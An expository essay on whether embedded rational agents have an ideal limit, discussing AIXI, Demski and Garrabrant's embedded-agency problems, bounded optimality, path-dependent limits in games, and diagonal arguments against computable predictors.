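# Can an Ideal Limit of Embedded Rational Agency Exist?

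## Ideal agents, and what changes when the agent is part of its world

An ideal rational agent is a theoretical decision-maker that chooses as well as possible, given its goals and what it has observed. Decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence use such ideals as standards for judging real decision-makers. Most of these ideals place the agent outside its world, where it interacts with the world only by sending actions and receiving observations. Theorists call such an agent dualistic. People, animals and computers are instead what theorists call embedded agents, because they are parts of the world, smaller than the whole, and other parts can change or predict them.

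It is an open question whether embedded agents have an ideal of their own. Such an ideal, called an embedded limit, would be something that embedded agents approach as their resources grow. The dispute over embedded limits largely starts from AIXI, the most fully worked-out dualistic ideal, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

### Policies, environments and mixtures

At each step an agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the (possibly random) next action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept for every history and action. A policy π and an environment ν together determine the probability of every possible history.

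Later rewards usually count for less than early ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the value of policy π in environment ν, from step t onwards and after history h, as

$$V_{\nu^{\pi}}(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h\right].$$

The factor in front keeps values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, and a reward of 0 now followed by 1 at every later step is worth 0.9.

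An agent that does not know its environment can spread its belief over a set of candidates, its hypothesis class. It gives each candidate a prior weight w(ν), predicts with the weighted average, and reweights after every percept:

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a), \qquad w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h, a)}{\xi(e \mid h, a)}.$$

The average ξ is a Bayesian mixture, and a policy with the highest value in ξ is Bayes-optimal.

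An agent has two buttons and considers two possible environments. In the first, only the left button gives a reward, which is always 1; in the second, only the right button does. The agent's prior gives these environments weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and γ is 0.9. If it presses left first and gets the reward, it keeps pressing left and earns a value of 1. If it gets nothing, the weight on the first environment drops to zero, the agent presses right from then on, and its value is 0.9. The weighted average is about 0.967. Trying right first gives about 0.933, so the Bayes-optimal policy starts with left. A policy that always presses right would do better in the second environment, earning 1 instead of 0.9, but would average only 1/3 across the two.

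Meulemans and colleagues build on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If the true environment has positive weight in the mixture, then with probability one the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it experiences. An agent whose hypothesis class excludes the true environment loses this guarantee.

### AIXI

Hutter met the condition by making the hypothesis class very large. AIXI considers every lower semicomputable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate with estimates that never decrease and that converge to the right value. These include all computable environments. Each environment ν gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a fixed reference machine that can run any program. An environment that needs ten more bits than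 another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis in a class defined by computability is a universal prior. Ray Solomonoff had devised one for pure prediction in the 1960s, and Hutter added actions and rewards.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give AIXI in a version with a last step m and no discounting:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

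The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the reference machine, and q ranges over the programs that, when fed the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Each program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(q). AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when their output differs from what it has seen. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step k to the end. The alternating sums and maxima are how AIXI plans. It averages over percepts, because it does not control them, and chooses the best actions. It then performs the first action of the plan, receives a percept, and repeats the whole calculation.

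AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. An experiment is worth doing when what it is likely to reveal raises expected future reward, as the first button press did above.

The claim that AIXI is an upper bound on intelligence rests on a score devised by Shane Legg and Hutter. An agent's score is its value in each computable environment, summed with the same preference for simplicity:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu^{\pi}}.$$

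No agent can beat AIXI on this measure, because AIXI maximises the average that defines the score. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use AIXI as the upper bound in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report of June 2026 that they have since revised. They note that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment, but that by definition no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. The agent that always presses right, for example, can beat AIXI in a particular environment but not on average. Elsewhere they call AIXI "the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence", which is a stronger claim because it assumes that the score measures intelligence. They concede one might object that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure of usefulness in ours.

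### An agent inside its environment

In a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain the gap between AIXI and real agents. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, and she faces four problems that Alexei does not.

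Emmy has no clearly defined channel for inputs and outputs. Picking the best action seems to require a function from actions to results, but Emmy's action is just another fact about her world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what the others would have led to. Copies make the problem worse, because two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences will do the same thing. Whether a robot's choice controls one body or both depends on where one draws the line around the agent, and AIXI's formula assumes that line has already been drawn.

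Emmy is also smaller than the world that contains her, so she cannot store even one complete model of it, let alone the vast collection of models that a Bayesian starts from. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this difference in size. Its world is a universal computer with local rules, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of that world. The paper proves that, however large the patch, the agent's environment has infinitely many possible states and the agent sees only part of it.

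Self-reference is the third obstacle. Suppose Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten, cares only about money, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To calculate what she should expect from taking the five, she has to condition on an event of probability zero, and the standard formula gives 0/0. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "taking 5 yields x, and taking 10 yields y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0".

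1. If S has a proof, a long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the five.
2. S is then true. The agent takes 5 and gets 5, and the claim about taking 10 holds emptily, because the agent does not take 10.
3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem states that a sufficiently strong logic which proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S.
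5. The agent finds that proof and takes the five.

More thinking does not help here, since it is the long search that leads the agent to the worse bill.

Lastly, Emmy is made of parts that can change. She can improve herself, but then has to make sure the improved version still wants what she wants. She can set up subsystems that end up working against her. The world can also damage her. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, credited to Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI in the robot's place would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions and never predicts them.

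Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four problems as separate. For instance, a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of the agent, and the copies spoil the clean channel. Wyeth's distinction between problems that come from a shortage of computing power and problems that do not matters more for the existence of a limit. Radiation damage is of the second kind. It reaches the robot through a side channel, a route that bypasses its official inputs and outputs, so a faster processor would not help. Growing resources can at best remove the first kind of problem, and the rest require a change in the definition of the agent.

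### Two conclusions from the same obstacles

Some take the obstacles to show that embedded agents have no unique ideal. Put as an argument:

1. An embedded agent is a program on a particular machine, in a particular world, among particular rivals, and which program does best depends on all three.
2. More resources do not remove this dependence. The world stays larger than the agent, and the rivals may grow as well.
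3. So ever better agents for different machines, worlds and rivals need not become more alike.
4. Therefore no single agent is the ideal that all of them approach.

The first premise fits a distinction in the post *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*. An action theory describes the best action, and a policy theory describes the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly. An agent theory describes the best way to physically build an agent, given its computational limits, so it will involve hardware. Wyeth similarly says that a complete theory of bounded agents would have to be something like an optimal program for one's own physical machine, or a set of programs for machines of every size.

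Lewandowski and colleagues support the second premise with a formal result that, in their setting, an agent of any capacity remains constrained and any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This result helps the argument less than it seems to, because their objective, interactivity, rewards an agent for continually finding new behaviour that it can learn to predict. An agent that stops learning is therefore suboptimal almost by definition. Following an ideal policy also doesn't require an agent to stop learning. A policy assigns actions to whole histories, so a single policy can prescribe learning forever, as AIXI's does.

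The more serious worry, which Wyeth raises, is that a theory of how an unbounded embedded agent should act risks being a "theory of nothing", because all agents in a computationally bounded universe are themselves bounded. One can let computing power increase and look for a limit, but the result may depend on how the agent's computing power grows relative to that of the rest of the world. Wyeth presents this as a risk and still proposes an unbounded embedded agent, so he does not fully accept the position his argument supports.

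The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. An ideal may be a limit that nothing real ever reaches. No plane is frictionless, yet real planes behave more and more like one as friction falls.
2. Real agents can approach an ideal in the same way, as their limits on memory, computation and information loosen.
3. AIXI fails as a theory of embedded agents because of particular features of its definition, such as the wall between agent and environment.
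4. A better definition can replace those features and still describe an ideal.
5. Therefore embeddedness is a reason to redefine the ideal, and no reason to give it up.

*Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a blog post on the study of human judgement, contains a version of the first premise. It concedes that people lack complete information, well-defined preferences and unlimited cognitive capacity, but argues that researchers rarely know how far people fall short, and that an idealised agent gives them an upper bound to compare behaviour with. This is a good defence of benchmarks in general, but a psychologist stands outside the people being measured, so a dualistic benchmark is enough for that purpose.

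Researchers have worked more directly on the third and fourth premises. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn the informal complaints about AIXI into theorems, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Meulemans and colleagues try to replace AIXI with agents that hold beliefs about universes, where a universe is one probability distribution over whole histories that describes the agent and its environment together. They present the theory as a step towards defining "the ideal, ultimate embedded intelligent agent", and as potentially a gold standard for embedded agents that learn among one another. Genewein and colleagues credit the theory with addressing two known faults of AIXI, that its hypotheses contain neither itself nor other agents like it. Hutter is a co-author of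 both papers. Meulemans and colleagues leave aside the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, which is the predicament of the robot among the radiation.

In the friction comparison, only one quantity goes to a limit. A block on a slope of angle θ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. As μ goes to zero, the acceleration goes to g sin θ, whatever the plane is made of and however μ shrinks. Embedded agents involve several quantities, including the computing power of the agent, of its rivals and of everything else, and there is no guarantee in advance that every way of taking these to their limits leads to the same agent. Defenders of the second argument need to show that it does, or accept a weaker kind of limit than the one in physics.

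### What "a limit exists" could mean

In the strongest sense, the limit is a single agent, meaning that for every history, the action probabilities of better and better agents converge to the same values. Even dualistic theories don't meet this requirement when two actions tie. If both buttons always gave a reward of 1, every policy would be optimal, so there would be no unique optimal policy.

A tie of that sort does no harm, which suggests a looser sense in which the limit is a class of equivalent agents. Its members may behave differently, but they are equal by some stated standard, such as value. Anyone who claims a limit in this sense has to specify the standard, because agents with equal value under a prior can have unequal value in the actual world.

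Or the limit may be a family, with a well-defined ideal for each free choice and no criterion for selecting among them. If we swap the weights in the two-button world, so that the environment that rewards the right button gets 2/3, the Bayes-optimal agent starts with the right button, and neither prior is a mistake. AIXI is such a family, with one member for each combination of reference machine and discount factor. Changing the reference machine shifts the bounds for program length and Solomonoff's prediction only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such theorem is known for AIXI.

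Much of the disagreement between the two positions depends on which sense is meant. Someone who denies a unique ideal can still accept that each combination of machine, world and rivals has a best agent, and those who hope for a better definition may also be content with a family of ideals, provided that its members agree about enough. A family with a member for every policy would rule nothing out, so it could not serve as a standard.

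### Criteria for a proposed ideal

Meulemans and colleagues have written down conditions that a theory of embedded universal intelligence should meet. The theory needs a class of policies, a class of environments and a class of universes, each broad enough to include everything computable of its kind. Any policy from the class, placed in any environment from the class, must produce a universe that is also in the class. And a policy that optimises on the basis of beliefs about those universes must itself be among the policies. They show that two different constructions satisfy the list, so the list does not single out one ideal. Judging a proposed limit takes a wider set of questions:

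1. What grows without bound? The agent's computing power, memory and lifetime are candidates, and so are those of its world and its rivals, and the proposal should fix how they grow relative to one another.
2. Do the agent's hypotheses include the agent? They should give positive weight to worlds that contain it, and to worlds that contain others as capable as it is.
3. Can anything compute the limit, or at least approximate it? An ideal that agents with finite resources cannot get closer to is a limit in name only.
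4. In what sense is the agent optimal, and can any agent be optimal in that sense? Some worlds contain traps, situations from which an agent can never recover the reward it has lost, and a learner may fall into one before it knows better.
5. By what rule does the agent value its own actions? The rule has to say what would follow from an action that the agent will not take, and what its choice implies about its copies.
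6. Does the result survive a change in the arbitrary parts of the definition, such as the reference machine or the prior? If it does not, the proposal describes a family, and its defenders should say how much the members have in common.

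## Specify what grows without bound

Computing power, memory, data and lifetime can all grow as an agent approaches an embedded limit, and so can its world and its rivals. When two quantities both go to infinity, the result can depend on how fast each grows. For example, the ratio x/y can tend to zero, one or infinity as both x and y grow without bound. Wyeth has this in mind when he warns that the limit of increasing compute may be path dependent. He gives no example, but a simple one shows that his concern is justified.

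### A locked box

As an illustration, suppose an agent can either walk away with 1 or try to open a box that contains 10. The key is a string of k random bits. The box displays a scrambled copy of the key, so the agent can check a guess by scrambling it in the same way. It has no quicker method than trying keys one after another, and it has time to test n of them. There are 2ᵏ possible keys, so the expected payoff of searching is

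$$10\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{n}{2^{k}}\right).$$

Suppose the agent's computer improves every year and the locks improve with it. If k = log₂ n − 1, there are n/2 keys. An agent that can test 1,024 keys faces a 9-bit lock, and an agent that can test about a million faces a 19-bit lock. The agent can always try every key, so searching yields 10 for certain and is the best action at every n.

If k = log₂ n + 10 instead, there are 1,024 keys for each one the agent can test. However fast its computer becomes, its chance of success stays at 1/1,024, so searching is worth about 0.01 and walking away is the best action. The ideal action differs between the two cases, even though n goes to infinity in both.

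The choice depends on the gap between k and log₂ n. With a gap of 3 bits, searching is worth 10/8 = 1.25, which is better than walking away. With a gap of 4 bits, it is worth 0.625, which is worse. If the gap keeps switching between 0 and 10 as n grows, the best action keeps switching too, so there is no limit. Increasing the quantities one at a time doesn't help either, because for any fixed lock a fast enough agent should search, but for any fixed agent a long enough key makes walking away better.

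More data or a longer life can change what the agent should do, even if its processor gets no faster. If 7 bits of the key leak to an agent that faces a gap of 10, the gap shrinks to 3 and the agent should search. Or suppose the box stays available and the agent can test another n keys at every time step. With a gap of 10, it will find the key within 1,024 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, searching until it finds the key is worth only about 0.1, so the agent should still walk away. At 0.999, the same plan is worth about 6.3.

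An agent with unlimited computing power would open every box, however long the key. Real agents also open the box at every n if the key is always one bit shorter than log₂ n. If the key is always ten bits longer than log₂ n, real agents walk away at every n, so in a sense they converge, but not to what the unlimited agent does. An ideal defined by making computing power infinite at the outset is therefore not always the limit of agents whose computing power grows.

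Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, open with a similar choice. A player sees a random odd n-bit number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number. In Halpern and Pass's model, players choose programs instead of actions, and each player's utility depends on the resources the program uses. Declining then becomes best once the computation costs more than the extra dollar it can earn. Their agents are charged for computation, while the agent at the box has a fixed allowance, but the same difficulty appears. If the numbers get longer while the charge for computing falls, the best choice depends on which changes faster.

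### Rivals that grow as well

People usually strengthen encryption because other people have faster computers, so we also need to specify how an agent's rivals grow. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, study a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Each step a player's program runs shrinks that player's payoff by a fixed fraction, ε for Alice and δ for Bob.

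A player with a faster computer loses a smaller fraction of the payoff per operation. If both players' payoffs halve after one second, and Alice's computer performs a million operations per second while Bob's performs a trillion, ε is roughly 10⁻⁶ and δ roughly 10⁻¹². Fortnow and Santhanam model the growth of computing power by letting both rates go to zero, with δ = εᶜ for a constant c, which is 2 in this example.

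Who wins depends on c and on how hard factoring is. If c is above 1 and some program can factor almost all x-bit numbers in time that grows more slowly than xᶜ, whatever fast method Alice uses to generate them, then Bob wins in every equilibrium that remains in the limit. If factoring takes longer than xᶜ by more than logarithmic factors, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a random number of slightly fewer than 1/ε bits and Bob gives up at once. As a hypothetical example, if the fastest possible method took x³ steps, Alice could win with c = 2 and Bob would win with c = 4, although both players' computing power grows without bound in either case.

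Fortnow and Santhanam also show that the result depends on how one defines an equilibrium in the limit. The equilibria above have to withstand a switch to any other fixed program. If they must also withstand programs chosen for the exact discount rates, Bob wins whenever his rate shrinks faster than Alice's, even if factoring is hard.

Memory gives an even sharper result. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Choosing at random guarantees each player an average of 0. Suppose the game repeats forever and each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that picks its move from its current state and changes state in response to the other player's move. The first player has s states and the rival has more, r. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*,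 reports a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath that if log r grows more slowly than s, the weaker player's average payoff still tends to 0 as s grows. When s is large, a rival with s¹⁰⁰ states therefore gains almost nothing, but one with 3ˢ states can win nearly every round, holding the weaker player's average close to −1.

The stronger machine wins by guessing a run of s moves and checking whether the weaker machine plays them. If the guess is right, the weaker machine must have returned to one of its s states, so it will loop for as long as the stronger machine repeats the matching moves. If the stronger machine has also guessed the length of the loop, it can win every round from then on. A guess of s coin faces is right about once in 2ˢ attempts, and the stronger machine needs enough states to hold all those guesses. An exponential advantage in states is therefore decisive, while a smaller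 one doesn't help. Neyman leaves open what happens when r, the stronger machine's number of states, is an exponential function of s with a small exponent.

Relative growth can also change which behaviour is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players without limits who repeat the game T times will defect throughout, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Neyman shows that equilibria with nearly full cooperation exist if the smaller automaton grows without bound but the logarithm of its size grows more slowly than T. The closely related theorems in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* also require such a bound on only one of the two automata. If the number of states in each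 automaton exceeds a certain exponential function of T, only the equilibria of unlimited players remain. So we can't say what rational players do "as memory becomes unlimited" without also saying how fast the game gets longer.

### The best program for a given machine

One way to avoid the question of paths is to leave the machine finite. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is the best one for its machine and its class of environments. For a machine M, let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that M can run. Let **E** be a class of environments, each with a probability, and let V(l, M, **E**) be the average utility, weighted by those probabilities, that M achieves by running program l. The best program is the one with the highest average:

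$$l_{\text{best}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Such a program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess against human grandmasters on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, which have 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible contents. Some of these are programs that play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score. A program that searched every game to its end would choose perfect moves but lose on time.

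The definition doesn't require an agent to work out its own best program, because it is a standard for the designer. Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for some simple tasks, including mail sorting, where the machine must read each postcode before the next letter arrives. At the best arrival rate in their simulation, the optimal sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. For the locked box, the bounded-optimal program searches if the gap is 3 bits or less and walks away otherwise, which is the right answer along every path.

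The weakness of the definition is that a slight change of machine can change the best program. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with ordinary algorithms by disregarding constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal, in the worst-case version, if there are constants b and x₀ such that for every rival program l′ and every complexity x above x₀,

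$$V^{*}(l,\,bM,\,x,\,\mathbf{E})\ \geq\ V^{*}(l',\,M,\,x,\,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here bM is the machine M made b times faster, and V* is the program's worst result in any environment of complexity x. Once the environments are complex enough, l needs only a constant-factor speedup to match any other program. An ordinary algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor meets this condition as a special case. In this definition, complexity goes to infinity while the machine stays fixed.

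They also define an average-case version, which drops the growing complexity and requires l's expected value on some machine bM to be at least that of every rival on M. Suppose the key to the locked box is 10 bits too long for M. A program that always searches earns about 0.01 on M, against 1 for walking away. On a machine 103 times faster, its chance of success is 103/1,024 and its expected payoff is just above 1, so it meets the condition. The program that always walks away meets it with no extra speed. The constant factor makes the definition less sensitive to the choice of machine, but here it also lets both the good program and the bad one qualify. Russell and Subramanian would be content with a program that meets the condition unless b were enormous, which leaves the acceptable size of b to judgement.

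Their strongest result concerns tasks with unknown deadlines. They run a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the best answer found so far. If the true deadline t falls between two of these, the program designed for the next deadline after t does at least as well as any program designed for t. Running it and all its predecessors takes less than 4t, so a machine four times as fast can finish in time. If the programs in the series are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the required speedup is four times the largest of their constants.

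They work through a case with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The doubling construction runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second procedure for the deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second procedure for the deadline of 8. If the true deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, an optimal program runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, with an expected quality of 0.25. On the same machine the doubling construction achieves only 0.16, because it runs the 2-second procedure twice and never finishes the 7-second one in time. On a machine four times faster it achieves about 0.55.

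Bounded optimality therefore defines one canonical quantity, the highest value that any program can achieve on a given machine in a given class of environments. The asymptotic version removes some of the dependence on the machine's speed, and the doubling construction removes the dependence on the deadline. The optimum still depends on the type of machine, the environments, their probabilities and the utility function, all of which someone has to choose.

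When rivals optimise at the same time, there may also be no combination of programs in which each is best against the others. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where they deduct 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move and 2 for using one that randomises. Against any given opponent, some single move does at least as well as a random mixture before the deduction and has a smaller deduction, so neither player randomises. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching moves. They prove that equilibria do exist under certain conditions, such as when randomising adds no deduction.

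Russell and Subramanian speculate that the best designs will be stable over a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machine is neither so small that slight changes matter nor so powerful that it can compute perfect decisions. If they are right, bounded-optimal agents could have a good deal in common. But the box is a small counterexample, because doubling the speed changes the best program when the gap is 4 bits, whether the key has 10 bits or 10,000. Russell and Subramanian also doubt that an agent that learns will have a stable best program if its memory is too small. It may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete, so a longer life would not by itself bring it closer to a fixed design.

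### The case for an unbounded embedded agent

Wyeth takes the opposite course and asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act. He does this because he thinks even an approximate theory of bounded agents would solve artificial intelligence in practice, which is a lot to require of a theory of embeddedness. Problems unrelated to limited computation, such as the corruption of an agent's actions, can be studied separately.

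The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an old objection to ideals of this sort, which is that every agent with a body has limited resources, so it is unclear whether an agent without limits is possible or even conceivable. In Lewandowski and colleagues' formal counterpart to the premise, an embedded agent's capacity cannot exceed the number of its internal states, which is finite.

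The encyclopedia notes that defenders compare the ideal to frictionless models in physics. The comparison is fair, but it supports the ideal only if agents converge to it, and agents who always face keys ten bits too long for them never approach the agent that opens every box.

Removing the limits can also leave no optimal agent. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's theory of "space-time embedded intelligence", the environment computes the agent and may replace it with a new one at every step. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Orseau and Ring define the best agent only among programs up to a certain length, because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long.

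Suppose radiation can corrupt the actions of the robot that cleans up a nuclear site. In this example with invented numbers, cleaning a room is worth 1, a robot that misbehaves does damage worth 10, and the radiation makes the robot misbehave with probability q. Entering the room is worth (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q, so the robot should enter if q is below 1/11. The calculation doesn't involve processor speed, so as long as q stays the same, the answer is the same along every path, and an unbounded ideal is well-posed for this problem.

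But q may depend on the hardware. Suppose each bit of memory has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping and causing misbehaviour. A robot with a million bits then has a q of about 0.001 and should go in, while a robot with a billion bits has a q of about 0.63 and should stay out. A robot could also use spare memory for error correction, which would lower q again. So Wyeth's distinction is sound, but one has to check whether each problem is independent of computing power.

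The heat produced by computation is a borderline case. Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a game in which an agent may take one prize from a box, or run a very long computation to crack the box open and take ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI cannot handle the game because it does not model itself as hardware that heats up. Wyeth thinks this is a poor example, since an approximation to AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn their consequences. He prefers a version in which the heat causes the hardware to make unintended decisions. In both versions the harm comes from the amount of computation, and "unlimited computation" does not specify how hot the agent gets.

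Wyeth makes his question precise with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult it. The environment and the other agents can use the same device, so the agent can reason about all of them. He considers this a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. That assumption specifies a path because it fixes the agent's power relative to its rivals'. An agent whose rivals remain exponentially more powerful, like the weaker player in matching pennies, needs a different ideal.

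## Check that the agent's hypotheses include the agent

Unlimited computing power doesn't help an agent learn about a world that it ruled out from the start. If an ideal agent lies outside its own hypothesis class, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem doesn't guarantee that it will learn in a world that contains another agent like it.

For example, suppose two agents repeatedly walk towards each other along a corridor. Each gets a reward of 1 if they pass on different sides and 0 if they collide. Each believes the other takes the north side with some fixed but unknown probability, which it estimates by counting. Both start as though they had already seen the other go north 1.5 times and south once. Both therefore expect north with probability 0.6, go south, and collide. The counts are now 1.5 and 2, so both expect south with probability 0.57, go north, and collide again. This continues forever. Each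 agent is Bayes-optimal for its prior, but its predictions drift towards 1/2 while the other agent follows a simple alternating pattern. Neither agent's hypotheses include an agent that learns by counting, as both of them do.

Adding the alternating pattern to the hypotheses wouldn't solve the problem. Both agents would come to believe in the pattern and respond to it in the same way, which would make it false. A larger hypothesis class also produces a different agent, so we would have to check whether the larger class includes the new agent.

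### A sequence that defeats any computable predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that a family of predictors fails this check. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction (*Solomonoff Induction*, 2026), Putnam required such a method to be computable and to learn every computable pattern, and showed that no method can meet both requirements. Let p be a predictor that reads the bits so far and gives a probability for the next one.

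1. Suppose p is computable.
2. Run p before any bits have arrived, and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less.
3. Show p that bit, run it again, and again write down a bit to which it gives 1/2 or less.
4. Repeat this forever. The procedure is itself a program, so the sequence it writes is computable.
5. At no step does p give the next bit a probability above 1/2, so p never learns this sequence.

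This is a diagonal argument. For example, suppose the rule sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). Before any bits arrive, this probability is 1/2, and we can break the tie by writing 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so we write 1. That returns it to 1/2, we write 0 again, and the sequence continues 0101 forever. The rule gives the bits that actually arrive probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on.

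A standard penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. A predictor's penalty is at least one bit at every step of its own diagonal sequence, while a program that gives each correct bit probability 1 has no penalty. The difference between their total penalties therefore grows without bound.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) shows that a predictor which learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. This is because the program that writes the diagonal sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to do the opposite, so it is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. The result holds even for predictors with unlimited time, storage and data. Program length must therefore also grow to approach a universal predictor, and no fixed program can become one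 by running for longer.

The argument carries over from predictors to agents. Suppose an agent must repeatedly press one of two buttons, and the environment runs a copy of the agent's program and rewards only the button the copy doesn't choose. The agent earns 0 at every step, although a policy that always pressed the other button would earn 1. If the agent randomises, the environment can reward the less likely button, and the agent earns at most 1/2 on average. The environment is computable whenever the agent is, so no computable agent learns to do well in every computable environment.

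### AIXI's beliefs and AIXI's actions

Hutter's hypothesis class for AIXI is larger than the class of computable environments. This blocks the diagonal argument for AIXI's beliefs, but the argument still applies to its actions.

Functions on the whole numbers show how an enlargement can help. No program can list every computable function that is defined for all inputs. If one could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃, ..., then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined for all inputs, but it would differ from every function on the list. A program can, however, list all computable functions if we include those that are undefined for some inputs because their programs never stop on those inputs. The argument then fails because fₙ(n) may be undefined.

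The same step works for probabilities. A lower semicomputable environment may run forever without producing its next percept, so the probabilities of the possible percepts can add up to less than 1. Distributions that allow this are called semimeasures. A program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a suitable weighted average of them is also lower semicomputable. Solomonoff's universal prior therefore belongs to its own hypothesis class, as does the mixture that AIXI uses.

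But predicting the next bit requires dividing the probability of the history plus that bit by the probability of the history. Estimates of both numbers only rise, but their ratio can move either way. If successive estimates are 0.10/0.20, 0.15/0.20 and 0.15/0.30, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and back to 0.5. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the universal prior's predictions are not lower semicomputable. If they were, one could compute a sequence by writing 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passes 1/2, then writing a 0 and starting again. The estimate would always pass 1/2 eventually, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and the predictor would learn it. The predictor would therefore give each of infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts its learning every computable sequence.

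A further difficulty is that AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable for at least some reference machines, although every environment it considers is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not computable for these machines. They also prove that any lower semicomputable deterministic policy is computable. Such a policy gives probability 1 to one action and 0 to the rest, so one can compute increasing lower bounds on these probabilities until one exceeds 0, which identifies the action.

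If two AIXIs share a world, each one's percepts can depend on the other's actions. The environment each faces then need not be lower semicomputable, so it may be missing from the hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues point out that any analysis that assumes the true environment is in the class no longer applies.

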